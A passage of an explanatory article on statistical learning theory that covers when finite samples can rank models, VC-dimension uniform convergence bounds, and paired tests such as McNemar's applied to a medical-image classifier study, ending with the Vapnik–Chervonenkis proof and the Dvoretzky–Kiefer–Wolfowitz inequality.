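# Finite-sample indistinguishability: which models data can tell apart, and what uniform convergence bounds say about it

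## What it means to tell models apart from a sample

Finite-sample indistinguishability means that a limited set of data does not show which of two predictive models makes fewer errors in general. This happens because a model's error rate on a sample differs by chance from its error rate on the whole population, so a worse model can look as good as a better one. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how computers infer general rules from examples, provides upper limits on this difference. The best-known limits depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a collection of models is. Researchers can use such a limit to prove that certain models differ in their general error rates. They sometimes also read it as proof that nobody could tell the remaining models apart, which is a separate and stronger claim.

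### Risk, sampling and model classes

Suppose a mail provider is choosing a spam filter. Each candidate filter is a model that takes a message and returns "spam" or "not spam". A filter's true risk (or population risk), R, is its expected error on new messages from the same traffic, which for yes-or-no answers is the probability of a wrong answer. The provider cannot compute R because most of the traffic has not arrived yet. But it can collect a sample of n = 3,000 messages, have its staff label them, and count each filter's mistakes. The share of messages a filter gets wrong is its empirical risk, Rₙ. A filter that makes 300 mistakes has an empirical risk of 0.10, but its true risk may be 0.09 or 0.12.

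The two numbers are related only because of how the sample was drawn. The theory assumes that every labelled example comes independently from one fixed probability distribution over messages and labels, and it assumes nothing else about that distribution. The labels may be noisy, for instance because people who label mail by hand make mistakes, and then even the best possible filter has a true risk above zero. Independence is the more demanding assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a field that violates it. Researchers there select by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random draw from all compounds.

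A model class is the set of models under consideration, and the provider has to fix it before looking at the sample. It can be a short list or an infinite set, such as all rules that flag a message if its length lies between a lower and an upper limit. Take two messages, of 200 and 900 characters. One of these interval rules flags both, another flags neither, and for each message there is a rule that flags it alone. The class can therefore produce all four possible labellings of the pair, which means that it shatters the pair. If we add a third message of 500 characters, the class can't shatter all three, because any interval that contains 200 and 900 also contains 500. No rule can flag the short and long messages without also flagging the one in between. The same obstacle arises for any three messages. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of points that a class shatters, so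 for interval rules it is 2.

A class needs to shatter only one set of d messages to have a VC dimension of at least d. Interval rules, for example, have a VC dimension of 2 even though they never separate two messages of equal length. In many classes d grows with the number of adjustable numbers, but the two are not the same. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) discusses a class of sine curves that has one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension. A small d limits how many different ways a class can label a sample. There are 1,024 ways to label ten messages, and interval rules can produce at most 56 of them.

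### Why a model chosen for its fit needs a stronger guarantee

For a single filter that the provider picked before collecting the sample, the law of large numbers applies: as n grows, the empirical risk converges to the true risk. Hoeffding's inequality adds the speed. For a fixed model f and any margin ε,

P( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 3,000 messages and ε = 0.03, the right-hand side is about 0.009. This means there is less than a one percent chance that the filter's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by three percentage points or more.

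The inequality requires that f not depend on the sample, but in practice it nearly always does, because people try many models and keep one that fits. Suppose 1,024 filters label messages by tossing a coin, so that each has a true risk of 0.5, and all are tested on the same ten messages. Any particular filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten correctly, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Anyone who then selects that filter sees an empirical risk of zero. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each filter fixed in advance, but it does not apply to the selected one, because the selection picks the filter whose empirical risk fell furthest below its true risk. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) derive the same kind of limit for a predictor chosen independently of the sample, and they call the predictor's dependence on the data the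 main difficulty in bounding the gap between empirical and true risk.

More data does not always help tell models apart. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct a case in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. Their classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for those inputs, and returns +1 for all others. Its empirical risk is zero at every sample size, but its true risk is 1/2, no better than guessing. Empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model in the class with the lowest empirical risk, may select this classifier if the class contains it.

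The remedy is a guarantee for the whole class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, observed that Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, concerns one event, while many applications judge a whole class of events from one and the same sample. They asked when the largest difference over the class goes to zero, and noted that it can fail to do so even in very simple examples. In the terms used above, uniform convergence holds with half-width ε if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

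|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε for every model f in the class.

Because this covers every member, it also covers whichever member the sample leads someone to choose.

For a short list, the guarantee comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model and adding the resulting bounds. If each of five filters has at most a 0.9 percent chance of straying by 0.03 or more, the chance that any of them does is at most 4.5 percent. The provider can therefore work with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05. This addition doesn't work for an infinite class such as the interval rules, so the proof uses the VC dimension d instead. A finite d limits how many ways the class can label a finite sample, which lets the proof treat the class like a finite list. Up to constants, uniform convergence then requires (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, as Sterkenburg sets out. With n examples and a fixed δ, the half-width ε is therefore of order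 √(d/n). If d is infinite, no sample size is large enough for every possible source.

The probability 1 − δ applies to the procedure of drawing a sample. If the provider drew many samples of 3,000 messages, then in at least 95 percent of them the empirical risks of all five filters would be within 0.03 of their true risks. Sterkenburg stresses that such a guarantee concerns what to expect before sampling and, strictly speaking, implies nothing about the particular model that results. Nobody can check afterwards whether the sample drawn was one of the exceptions.

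### From a half-width to a ranking

Suppose the sample is not unlucky, so every model's empirical risk lies within ε of its true risk. If two models' empirical risks differ by more than 2ε, the model with the lower empirical risk also has the lower true risk.

If the empirical risk of f exceeds that of g by more than 2ε, then f also has the higher true risk. The true risk R(f) is at least Rₙ(f) − ε, and R(g) is at most Rₙ(g) + ε. Since Rₙ(f) − ε is larger than Rₙ(g) + ε, R(f) > R(g).

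The unseparated set consists of all models whose empirical risk lies within 2ε of the lowest. Write m for the model with the lowest empirical risk and b for the model with the lowest true risk. The best model b always belongs to the set, because

Rₙ(b) ≤ R(b) + ε ≤ R(m) + ε ≤ Rₙ(m) + 2ε.

The set also cannot contain a very bad model. For any member f,

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + ε ≤ Rₙ(m) + 3ε ≤ Rₙ(b) + 3ε ≤ R(b) + 4ε.

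Every member's true risk is therefore within 4ε of the best. The bound for m itself is tighter. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show that its excess risk, its true risk minus that of the best model in the class, is at most twice the largest gap, or 2ε.

Sampling error shifts each model's error rate by at most ε, so the observed difference between two models can lie anywhere within 2ε of the true one. If R(f) exceeds R(g) by more than 4ε, the observed difference must therefore exceed 2ε, which is enough to rank them. With ε = 0.03, a filter that errs on 10 percent of all mail and one that errs on 20 percent may appear only four points apart. That is less than 2ε, so the provider could not rank them by this rule.

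The following invented results for the five filters illustrate the rules. The half-width is 0.03, so we can tell two filters apart only if their observed results differ by more than 0.06.

| Filter | Mistakes in 3,000 | Empirical risk | Range for the true risk | In the unseparated set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.100 | 0.070–0.130 | yes |
| B | 324 | 0.108 | 0.078–0.138 | yes |
| C | 465 | 0.155 | 0.125–0.185 | yes |
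| D | 510 | 0.170 | 0.140–0.200 | no |
| E | 720 | 0.240 | 0.210–0.270 | no |

Unless the sample is unlucky, filter D is certainly worse than A, and E is certainly worse than all the others. Filter C stays in the unseparated set because its range slightly overlaps A's, even though its record is much poorer. The relation "not separated from" is not transitive, since A is not separated from C and C is not separated from D, but A and D are separated. The unseparated set is therefore defined by distance from the lowest empirical risk, not as a group of mutually equivalent models.

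Work on Rashomon sets also uses a margin of this kind. A Rashomon set contains every model whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) widens this tolerance by a term that depends on sample size, so that the set computed from data recovers the models that are near-best for the population.

### Not separated by this bound, or not separable at all

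One might conclude from the table that 3,000 messages are too few to rank A, B and C. Parikh (2026) draws a more general conclusion of this kind in *Why are there many equally good models?*, which surveys the reasons why many different models often fit a data set about equally well. One of these reasons is sample size. For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of size n, the gap between empirical and population risk is at most of order √(d/n) with high probability. Parikh writes that models whose population risks differ by less than this bound "are indistinguishable from finite ...". On this account, the ambiguity shrinks as n grows and vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

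The statement about the gap is a standard theorem, but the conclusion about the models does not follow from it. An upper bound on the gap proves that large differences will be visible. To prove that small differences are invisible, we would have to show that the gap is as large as the bound allows for the models in question, and that no better way of using the sample could detect them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf face the same difficulty when they apply their bound to the class of all possible classifiers. The bound does not shrink with n there, but they point out that this alone does not show that empirical risk minimisation fails, because a shrinking bound is only a sufficient condition for success. The method does fail on that class, but showing this takes a further proof.

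The unseparated set also depends partly on which bound is used. For the interval rules, with 3,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the inequality that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 gives a half-width of about 0.24. The version in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's survey gives about 0.16 for the same rules and messages. Two interval rules with empirical risks of 0.10 and 0.50 would therefore count as unseparated under the 1971 inequality, which requires a difference of 0.47, but as separated under the survey's version, which requires 0.33.

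A sample can give strong evidence that one model is better than another even when their empirical risks differ by less than a uniform bound requires. The empirical risks of filters A and B differ by 0.008, far below the required 0.06. Suppose B is A with one extra rule, and the two disagree on only 30 of the 3,000 messages. Exactly one filter is right on each of these messages, and A is right on 27 of them. If the true risks were equal, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would have a probability below 1 in 100,000. The sample therefore gives very strong evidence that A is better. The half-width does not reflect this evidence because it limits each filter's error separately and ignores that A and B mostly err on the same messages. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual method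 of adding up one chance of error per model cannot capture dependencies between the models.

A claim that no method can do better requires a result that covers all methods, such as a minimax lower bound, which gives an error that no method can avoid on the hardest data source. According to *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026), the unavoidable excess risk is of order √(d/n) if even the best model in the class errs fairly often, and it falls to order d/n as the best model approaches perfection. For d = 30 and n = 3,000, √(d/n) is 0.10 and d/n is 0.01. So Parikh's rate is a real limit for some sources. But the hardest source is a mathematical construction that the provider's mail may not resemble. The limit also applies to the excess risk of the model a method returns, so it does not imply that any particular pair of models cannot be ranked.

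If a sample cannot tell a particular pair of filters apart, the reason must lie in the pair itself. Suppose a sixth filter agrees with A on all but one message in a million. With a probability of about 99.7 percent, a sample of 3,000 contains no message on which they differ, so the two filters have identical records, message by message. No analysis of that sample can then rank them without assuming a connection between the rare messages and the common ones. Their true risks differ by at most one in a million, which is thousands of times smaller than the difference the sample revealed between A and B.

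## Fifty medical-image classifiers compared on one test set

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to read medical images and checked which of them they could tell apart using the test data. They concluded that they could tell almost none apart, and that choosing a single network for a clinic is therefore arbitrary. But a second statistical test in their methods section, run on the same networks and images, separates hundreds of the networks.

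### The networks and the images

Every network began as a copy of one already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The researchers replaced the values in its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a diagnosis, with random numbers and then trained the whole network on medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of dataset and architecture (the network's layout), varying only the random starting values of the last layer. Five datasets and four architectures gave 1,000 networks for the main experiment. The researchers used the other 500 to compare a small and a large version of one architecture, EfficientNet.

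The datasets differ greatly in size. The last column shows how far accuracy varied among 50 copies of the small EfficientNet.

| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Mean accuracy ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 1,712 | 3,421 | 99.0 ± 0.1% |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 2,392 | 8,825 | 95.2 ± 0.3% |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 97,477 | 10,832 | 1,000 | 86.7 ± 1.3% |
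| Chest X-ray | 223,414 | 234 | 500 | 83.0 ± 0.3% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 78 | 156 | 84.7 ± 3.7% |

Accuracy varied most on the breast ultrasound dataset, which has the fewest images. The widest spread that Lockfisch and colleagues mention, up to 16 percentage points, was on this dataset with the ResNet50 architecture. The best of these 50 networks misclassified 15 of the 156 test images (9.6 percent), and the average error rate was 16.1 percent. The first network they trained, which they used to choose the learning rate for the others, misclassified 30 images (19.2 percent).

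### Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound

None of the networks trained on the test images, so for the purposes of the test the list of 50 was fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each network. To cover all 50 at once we add up their separate chances of straying, as for the five spam filters. This step is called the union bound, and for k models it gives

P( some model's gap is at least ε ) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

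Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) state this formula in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* for any finite set of models that someone could have listed before seeing the data. With k = 50, n = 156 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.156, or about 16 percentage points. The unseparated set then extends 31 points above the lowest error rate, from 9.6 to about 41 percent, so a network that got two images in five wrong could not be ruled out as the best.

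The number of models has little effect on the half-width because it enters the bound through a logarithm. The half-width would be 10.9 points for a single network and 19.8 for 5,000. The number of images has a much larger effect, and getting the half-width down to one point for 50 networks would take about 38,000 images.

### Clopper–Pearson intervals

The interval from Hoeffding's inequality is wide partly because it has to hold for every possible error rate. On 156 images, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of 4.0 points for a network whose true risk is 50 percent and 2.4 points for one whose true risk is 10 percent, but Hoeffding's inequality gives both the same half-width.

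A Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of mistakes instead. Its upper end is the true error rate at which a network would have only a 2.5 percent chance of making as few mistakes as it did, and its lower end is defined the same way for making as many. For 15 mistakes in 156 images, the interval runs from 5.5 to 15.4 percent. Lockfisch and colleagues looked for the smallest higher error rate whose interval does not overlap this one, following a method by Paes and colleagues for choosing the tolerance of a Rashomon set. They found 21.8 percent, or 34 mistakes. They therefore could not separate the best network from those with error rates between 9.6 and 21.8 percent, a range 12.2 points wide instead of 31.

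They base their main claim on this method. They report that it could distinguish only two of the networks in the main experiment, both of which applied the ConvNeXt architecture to abdominal CT.

That claim appears to conflict with the 16-point spread for the breast-ultrasound ResNet50s. On the test images, a network 16 points worse than the best would have an error rate of 25.6 percent, well outside the range. On the 78 validation images, the range is wider, from 5.1 to 21.8 percent, and a 16-point spread would just fit. The paper does not say which set of images was used to calculate the spread. Either it was the validation images, or at least one more network was distinguishable on the test images.

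The range for chest X-rays is also too narrow. For ResNet50 it runs from 16.8 to 19.9 percent, although 500 independent cases would give a range more than twice as wide. The published figures match 2,500 cases, the total if the five diagnoses for each of the 500 images are counted as independent. But an image that is hard to read for one diagnosis may well be hard for the others too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the effect of such grouping in a reading test for language models, with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

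Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. If two networks are tested on separate images and their 95 percent intervals just touch, a direct test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is not a formal test and that the method can miss small but significant differences. The method is even weaker in their study because all the networks classified the same images.

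### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two models case by case. Let b be the number of images that only the first network classifies correctly, and c the number that only the second does. If the two have the same true risk, each of these b + c images is equally likely to favour either network. The test therefore computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and declares a difference at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, do not enter the formula. This is the same reasoning that separated spam filters A and B on the 30 messages where they disagreed.

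Lockfisch and colleagues compared the best breast-ultrasound ResNet50 with each of the other 49 in this way. On the test images, 20 of the 49 (40.8 percent) were indistinguishable from the best, and the other 29 were significantly different.

The reason is that these networks mostly agree. Two ResNet50s drawn at random from the 50 gave the same answer on 90.0 percent of the breast images, so they disagreed on about 16. There are only two possible diagnoses, so exactly one network is right whenever two disagree. If one network is right on 12 of the 16 and the other on 4, then z = 2, which is just enough to be significant. That is a difference of eight images, or 5.1 points. The average network made about ten more mistakes than the best, which is significant if the two disagree on at most 26 images. So it is unsurprising that more than half of the networks were significantly worse than the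 best.

The next table shows how far another network's error rate must be above the best network's 9.6 percent for each method to distinguish the two. The second column treats each comparison on its own, and the third accounts for there being 50 networks, as the union bound does.

| Method | Single comparison | Valid for all 50 networks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 21.7 points | 31.2 points |
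| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 12.2 points | about 22 points |
| McNemar's test, with 16 disagreements | 5.1 points | about 9 points |

Comparing networks image by image makes a larger difference than correcting for the number of networks, which is 50. Even with the correction, McNemar's test distinguishes some networks that the uncorrected intervals do not.

The other datasets show the same contrast. Across all 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, McNemar's test distinguished 434 of 980 networks from the best in their group on the test images. For abdominal CT with ConvNeXt, McNemar's test found 43 inferior networks, while the interval method found two. The claim that nearly all the networks are statistically indistinguishable therefore holds only for the interval method.

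### The disagreement rate and the number of cases needed

To see how much pairing helps in general, give each case a score of 1 if only model A is wrong, −1 if only model B is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the two empirical risks. Let D be the disagreement rate and Δ the difference in true risk. With two possible answers, the score has a variance of D − Δ², which is close to D when Δ is small. (With more than two answers, both models can be wrong in different ways, and D should then count only the cases on which exactly one is right.)

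If we ignore the pairing and treat the two error rates as independent, the variance is R(A)(1 − R(A)) + R(B)(1 − R(B)). Miller shows that the paired variance is smaller whenever the two models tend to find the same cases hard, and he calls this a "free" reduction. For example, the breast-ultrasound networks disagree on 10 percent of images, whereas two networks with error rates of 16.1 percent would disagree on 27 percent if they made their mistakes independently.

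The disagreement rate also determines how many cases a comparison needs. Suppose we want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the 5 percent level. The difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80 percent. The standard error is roughly √(D/n), so

n ≈ 7.84 × D / Δ².

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the version of the formula that keeps the small Δ² term in the variance. For two models that differ by one percentage point and disagree on 4 percent of cases, the formula gives about 3,100 cases. If their error rates are 10 and 11 percent and we ignore the pairing, we need about 14,700 cases for each model.

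An independent simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) agrees with the formula. It compares two classifiers that disagree on 10 percent of cases and differ by two points in accuracy. The formula gives 1,960 as the number of cases needed to detect that difference. In the simulation, the statistical test had nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting it with 2,000 cases and about a 25 percent chance with 500.

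Pairing usually reduces the required test size by less than in the example with 4 percent disagreement. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard for language models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Pairing also does not remove the need for large tests. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close for the test to distinguish reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject.

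If D is 10 percent for the breast-ultrasound networks, detecting a one-point difference would take about 7,800 images, 50 times as many as the test set contains. With the set's 156 images, the smallest difference the test would detect 80 percent of the time is about 7 points.

### How far the 40.8 percent can be trusted

Lockfisch and colleagues identified the best network using the same 156 images on which they then compared it with the others. Some of its lead is therefore luck, and McNemar's test does not allow for this because it assumes that the two networks were chosen before seeing the results.

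A study of repeated training suggests how large the effect could be. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the random seed. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Most of the variation between seeds came from the limited size of the test set, because the networks made nearly independent errors around a common pattern.

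If all 50 ultrasound networks also had the same true risk, and any two disagreed on 10 percent of images, chance alone would give their test error rates a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The network with the lowest test error would typically beat the average by 4 points. Roughly 30 percent of the others would then be significantly worse than it by McNemar's test, even though their true risk was the same.

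The observed figures are larger than this. The best network beat the average by 6.5 points, and 59 percent of the others were significantly different from it. The 16-point spread is also wider than the spread chance would usually produce, about 8 points on the test images or 11 on the validation images. So some networks probably are worse than others. Jordan found real differences between seeds when training was unstable, for example when adapting one large language model to a new task. Training on only 546 ultrasound images may be a similar case, but confirming this would take a fresh set of images.

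Comparing the other networks with the first one avoids most of the selection problem, because nobody chose the first network for its test result. On the test images, 75.5 percent of the other breast-ultrasound ResNet50s were indistinguishable from it, and 12 differed. If all the networks were equal, we would expect two or three to differ by chance. The 12 tests share a reference network, so they are not independent evidence, but they also point to some real differences.

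The number of tests is another reason for caution. The paper summarises 3,920 tests, each at the 5 percent level, from two reference networks, two sets of images and 20 groups of 49 comparisons. Dividing the significance level by 49 would correct for the number of tests within a group and raise the required split of 16 disagreements from 12–4 to 15–1. With a larger test set, paired results can remain significant under much stricter corrections. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, give an example with 10,000 handwritten digits, in which one classifier makes 200 mistakes and another 170. If the first alone misclassifies 40 digits and the second alone misclassifies 10, the second remains significantly better even after correcting for 4,545 comparisons. Separate intervals for the two error rates could no longer distinguish the classifiers after 50 experiments.

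With so few disagreements, the result can also depend on the version of McNemar's test. A split of 12 to 4 has a p-value of 0.046 in the standard version, but 0.077 in the exact version. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version detects real differences considerably less often than the standard one.

The 20 networks that the test did not separate from the best are not necessarily equal to it. If one of them had a true risk 3 points higher and disagreed with the best network on 10 percent of images, a test on 156 images would miss the difference nearly four times in five. Kotawala likewise argues that an unresolved pair on a leaderboard shows that the benchmark is too small for a gap of that size, not that the two models are equally good.

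### Using the same test set again and again

The union bound assumes that the list of models does not depend on the test results, which is false once people use earlier scores to build new models. Suppose someone labels the 156 breast images by coin toss, does this 50 times, and learns each score. They reverse every set of labels that scored below 50 percent, then let the 50 sets vote on each image. The vote will score about 67 percent on average, although coin tosses reveal nothing about new patients. This is 17 points above chance, more than the 15.6 that the union bound allows for 50 fixed models, because the vote was constructed from the scores. A valid bound has to cover every model that the scores could have led to, and Mania and colleagues note that the error can then grow like √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). In practice, image benchmarks have been more reliable than this example suggests.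 For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which had been heavily reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the researchers attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. Language-model benchmarks can be less reliable under deliberate attack. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) combined thousands of random rules for choosing between two language models, much like the coin-toss vote. When the leaderboard released scores for each task, the combined rule ranked first on the reused questions, but not on held-out ones, in 88 to 100 percent of trials on four benchmarks. They leave open how often ordinary development has this effect.

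Pairing, or testing all models on the same images, helps explain why reusing a test set distorts rankings less than scores. A set of images that happens to be easy raises every model's score but changes the differences between models much less. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. Yadav and Bottou reached a similar conclusion after reconstructing 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been released. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from those on the 10,000 digits that researchers had used for 25 years, but the choice between classifiers remained broadly reliable.

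In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks, and deliberately chose training settings such as the learning rate by their results on the test set. On one language task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, this raised scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points compared with choosing the settings on separate validation data. But when they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the eight architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single adjacent pair swapped places. They chose the settings to try by random search, which does not use earlier scores, so a more adaptive search could bias the results more.

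Limiting the feedback can restore a guarantee even for an adaptive search. Bertran and colleagues let AI research agents submit up to 50 models to a validation set and told them only whether each model improved on the best so far. With at most seven improvements, about 14 million possible sequences of answers lead to the seventh improvement, and the union bound can cover all of them. On 5,000 validation cases, the half-width for the final model is 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for 50 models fixed in advance.

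## A cut-off on a single measurement

A union bound could cover the medical-image networks because there were only fifty of them, but some very simple classes contain infinitely many prediction rules. Suppose a laboratory measures a substance in the blood on a scale from 0 to 100, and a clinic calls a patient positive if the measurement exceeds a cut-off t. Every real number t gives a rule, so the number of models k in the union bound is infinite and the bound is useless. Yet these rules are very limited in how they can label patients. A cut-off can label any single patient either way, but it can never label two patients so that the one with the lower measurement is positive and the other is negative. The class therefore has VC dimension 1.

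Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 how to use this inflexibility to prove a guarantee that holds for all cut-offs at once. Their proof is short and works for any class with a finite VC dimension, but the resulting bound is much looser than necessary. Sharper methods exist for cut-offs, so we can measure how much looser it is.

### The proof: a second sample and random swaps

If 1,000 patients all have different measurements, there are 1,001 places to put a cut-off among them, and all cut-offs in the same place label the sample identically. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, explains that these groups of cut-offs matter because the sample can only guide the choice between groups. A choice within a group does not depend on the sample and so introduces no bias. A union bound over the 1,001 groups is not enough for a proof, because two cut-offs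 in the same group have the same empirical risk but usually different true risks, as some patients outside the sample fall between them. The proof therefore first replaces the true risk with a quantity that depends on finitely many patients.

To do this, imagine a second sample of n patients from the same source, which nobody actually collects. Textbooks call it a ghost sample. Suppose that on the real sample the empirical risk of some cut-off t* is more than ε away from its true risk. We found t* by looking at the real sample, so as far as the ghost sample is concerned it is a rule fixed in advance. If n is at least 2/ε², Chebyshev's inequality gives a probability of at least one half that the error rate of t* on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its true risk. The error rates of t* on the two samples then differ by at least ε/2. It follows that

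P(some cut-off's gap exceeds ε) ≤ 2 P(some cut-off's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2).

The right-hand side no longer contains the true risk.

Because both samples come from the same source, drawing 2n patients and dividing them at random into two halves gives the same probabilities as drawing the halves separately. Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over all possible orderings of the 2n patients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler version, which pairs each real patient with a ghost patient and tosses a coin to decide which of the two goes into which sample. The patients and their labels are now fixed, and only the coins are random. For a given cut-off, a pair affects the difference between the samples only if the cut-off is right about one patient and wrong about the other, in which case the coin decides which sample gets the mistake. A large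 difference would require the coins to put many more of these mistakes in one sample than in the other. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a difference of at least ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8).

Finally, we add up these probabilities. Two cut-offs that label all 2n patients identically also make identical mistakes, so any coin sequence gives both the same difference. We therefore need only one term for each distinct labelling, and cut-offs can label 2n patients in at most 2n + 1 ways. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.31, the probability for each labelling is about 0.000012. Adding this over all 2,001 labellings gives at most 2.4 percent, and the factor of 2 from the ghost sample raises the total to 4.9 percent.

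### The growth function and the Sauer–Shelah lemma

For other classes, the proof changes only in the number of labellings. The growth function m(r) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on r points. For cut-offs m(r) = r + 1. For any class, m(r) = 2ʳ as long as r is no larger than the VC dimension d, because the class then shatters some set of r points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the growth function beyond that:

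m(r) ≤ C(r,0) + C(r,1) + … + C(r,d),

where C(r,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of r. For d = 1 this is 1 + r, which is exactly the number for cut-offs. For the interval rules of the spam example, with d = 2 and ten messages, it is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

The proof is by induction. Set one of the r points aside. Every labelling of the remaining r − 1 points extends to one or two labellings of all r. The total is therefore the number of labellings of the r − 1 points plus the number of those that extend both ways. The labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter d points, because together with the point set aside they would then shatter d + 1. If B(r,d) is the largest possible number of labellings of r points that do not shatter any d + 1 of them, we get

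B(r,d) ≤ B(r−1,d) + B(r−1,d−1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same recursion, which leads to the sum above. For cut-offs, we can set aside the patient with the highest measurement. Only one labelling of the others, all negative, lets that patient be either positive or negative, so each additional patient adds exactly one labelling.

*In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) describes the lemma's odd history. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced a version without proof in a three-page note in 1968. Norbert Sauer later proved his version after the mathematician Paul Erdős told him that the question had come up, though Sauer could not remember in what context. Sauer's 1972 bound is better than the one Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971, and is the best possible. Even for cut-offs, the general bound from 1971 is r² + 1 instead of r + 1, which would widen the half-width for 1,000 patients from 0.31 to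 0.40.

Most importantly, the number of labellings grows like a power of n, so the exponentially shrinking factor exp(−nε²/8) eventually outweighs it. A class with infinite VC dimension can produce 4ⁿ labellings on 2n points, and the bound then exceeds 1 for every possible ε, however large the sample.

### The 1971 inequality and its constants

Together, the three steps give the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For n ≥ 2/ε²,

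P( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε for some f in the class ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the half-width

ε = √( 8 ln(4 m(2n)/δ) / n ).

At 95 percent confidence, the half-width is 0.31 for 1,000 patients and 0.036 for 100,000. With 1,000 patients, a cut-off that misclassifies 20 percent of the sample could have any true risk from 0 to 51 percent. A hundred times as much data shrinks the half-width by a factor of 8.5 instead of 10, because the logarithm grows from 12.0 to 16.6.

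Most of the width comes from the 8 in the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed rule has exp(−2nε²), an exponent 16 times as large. Replacing ε with ε/2 in the ghost-sample step accounts for a factor of 4, and the bound on the difference between the two samples accounts for the other factor of 4. With Hoeffding's exponent and the same number of labellings, the half-width for 1,000 patients would be 0.077. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) quotes a later inequality by Vapnik with exp(−nε²), which gives 0.11.

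A plain union bound can give a smaller half-width here than the 1971 inequality. If the laboratory reports measurements to one decimal place, there are only about 1,000 different cut-offs, and the formula for a finite list gives a half-width of 0.073. With four decimal places there are about a million cut-offs, and the half-width is still only 0.094. The 1971 inequality is more general, since it requires no list of cut-offs and no information about how the laboratory rounds.

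### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

Statisticians had studied a closely related problem long before 1971. The distribution function F(t) is the share of the population with a measurement of at most t, and its empirical version Fₙ(t) is the same share in the sample. Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the largest difference between the two goes to zero as n grows, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis obtain Glivenko's theorem as an example of their own result. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds the speed:

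P( |Fₙ(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

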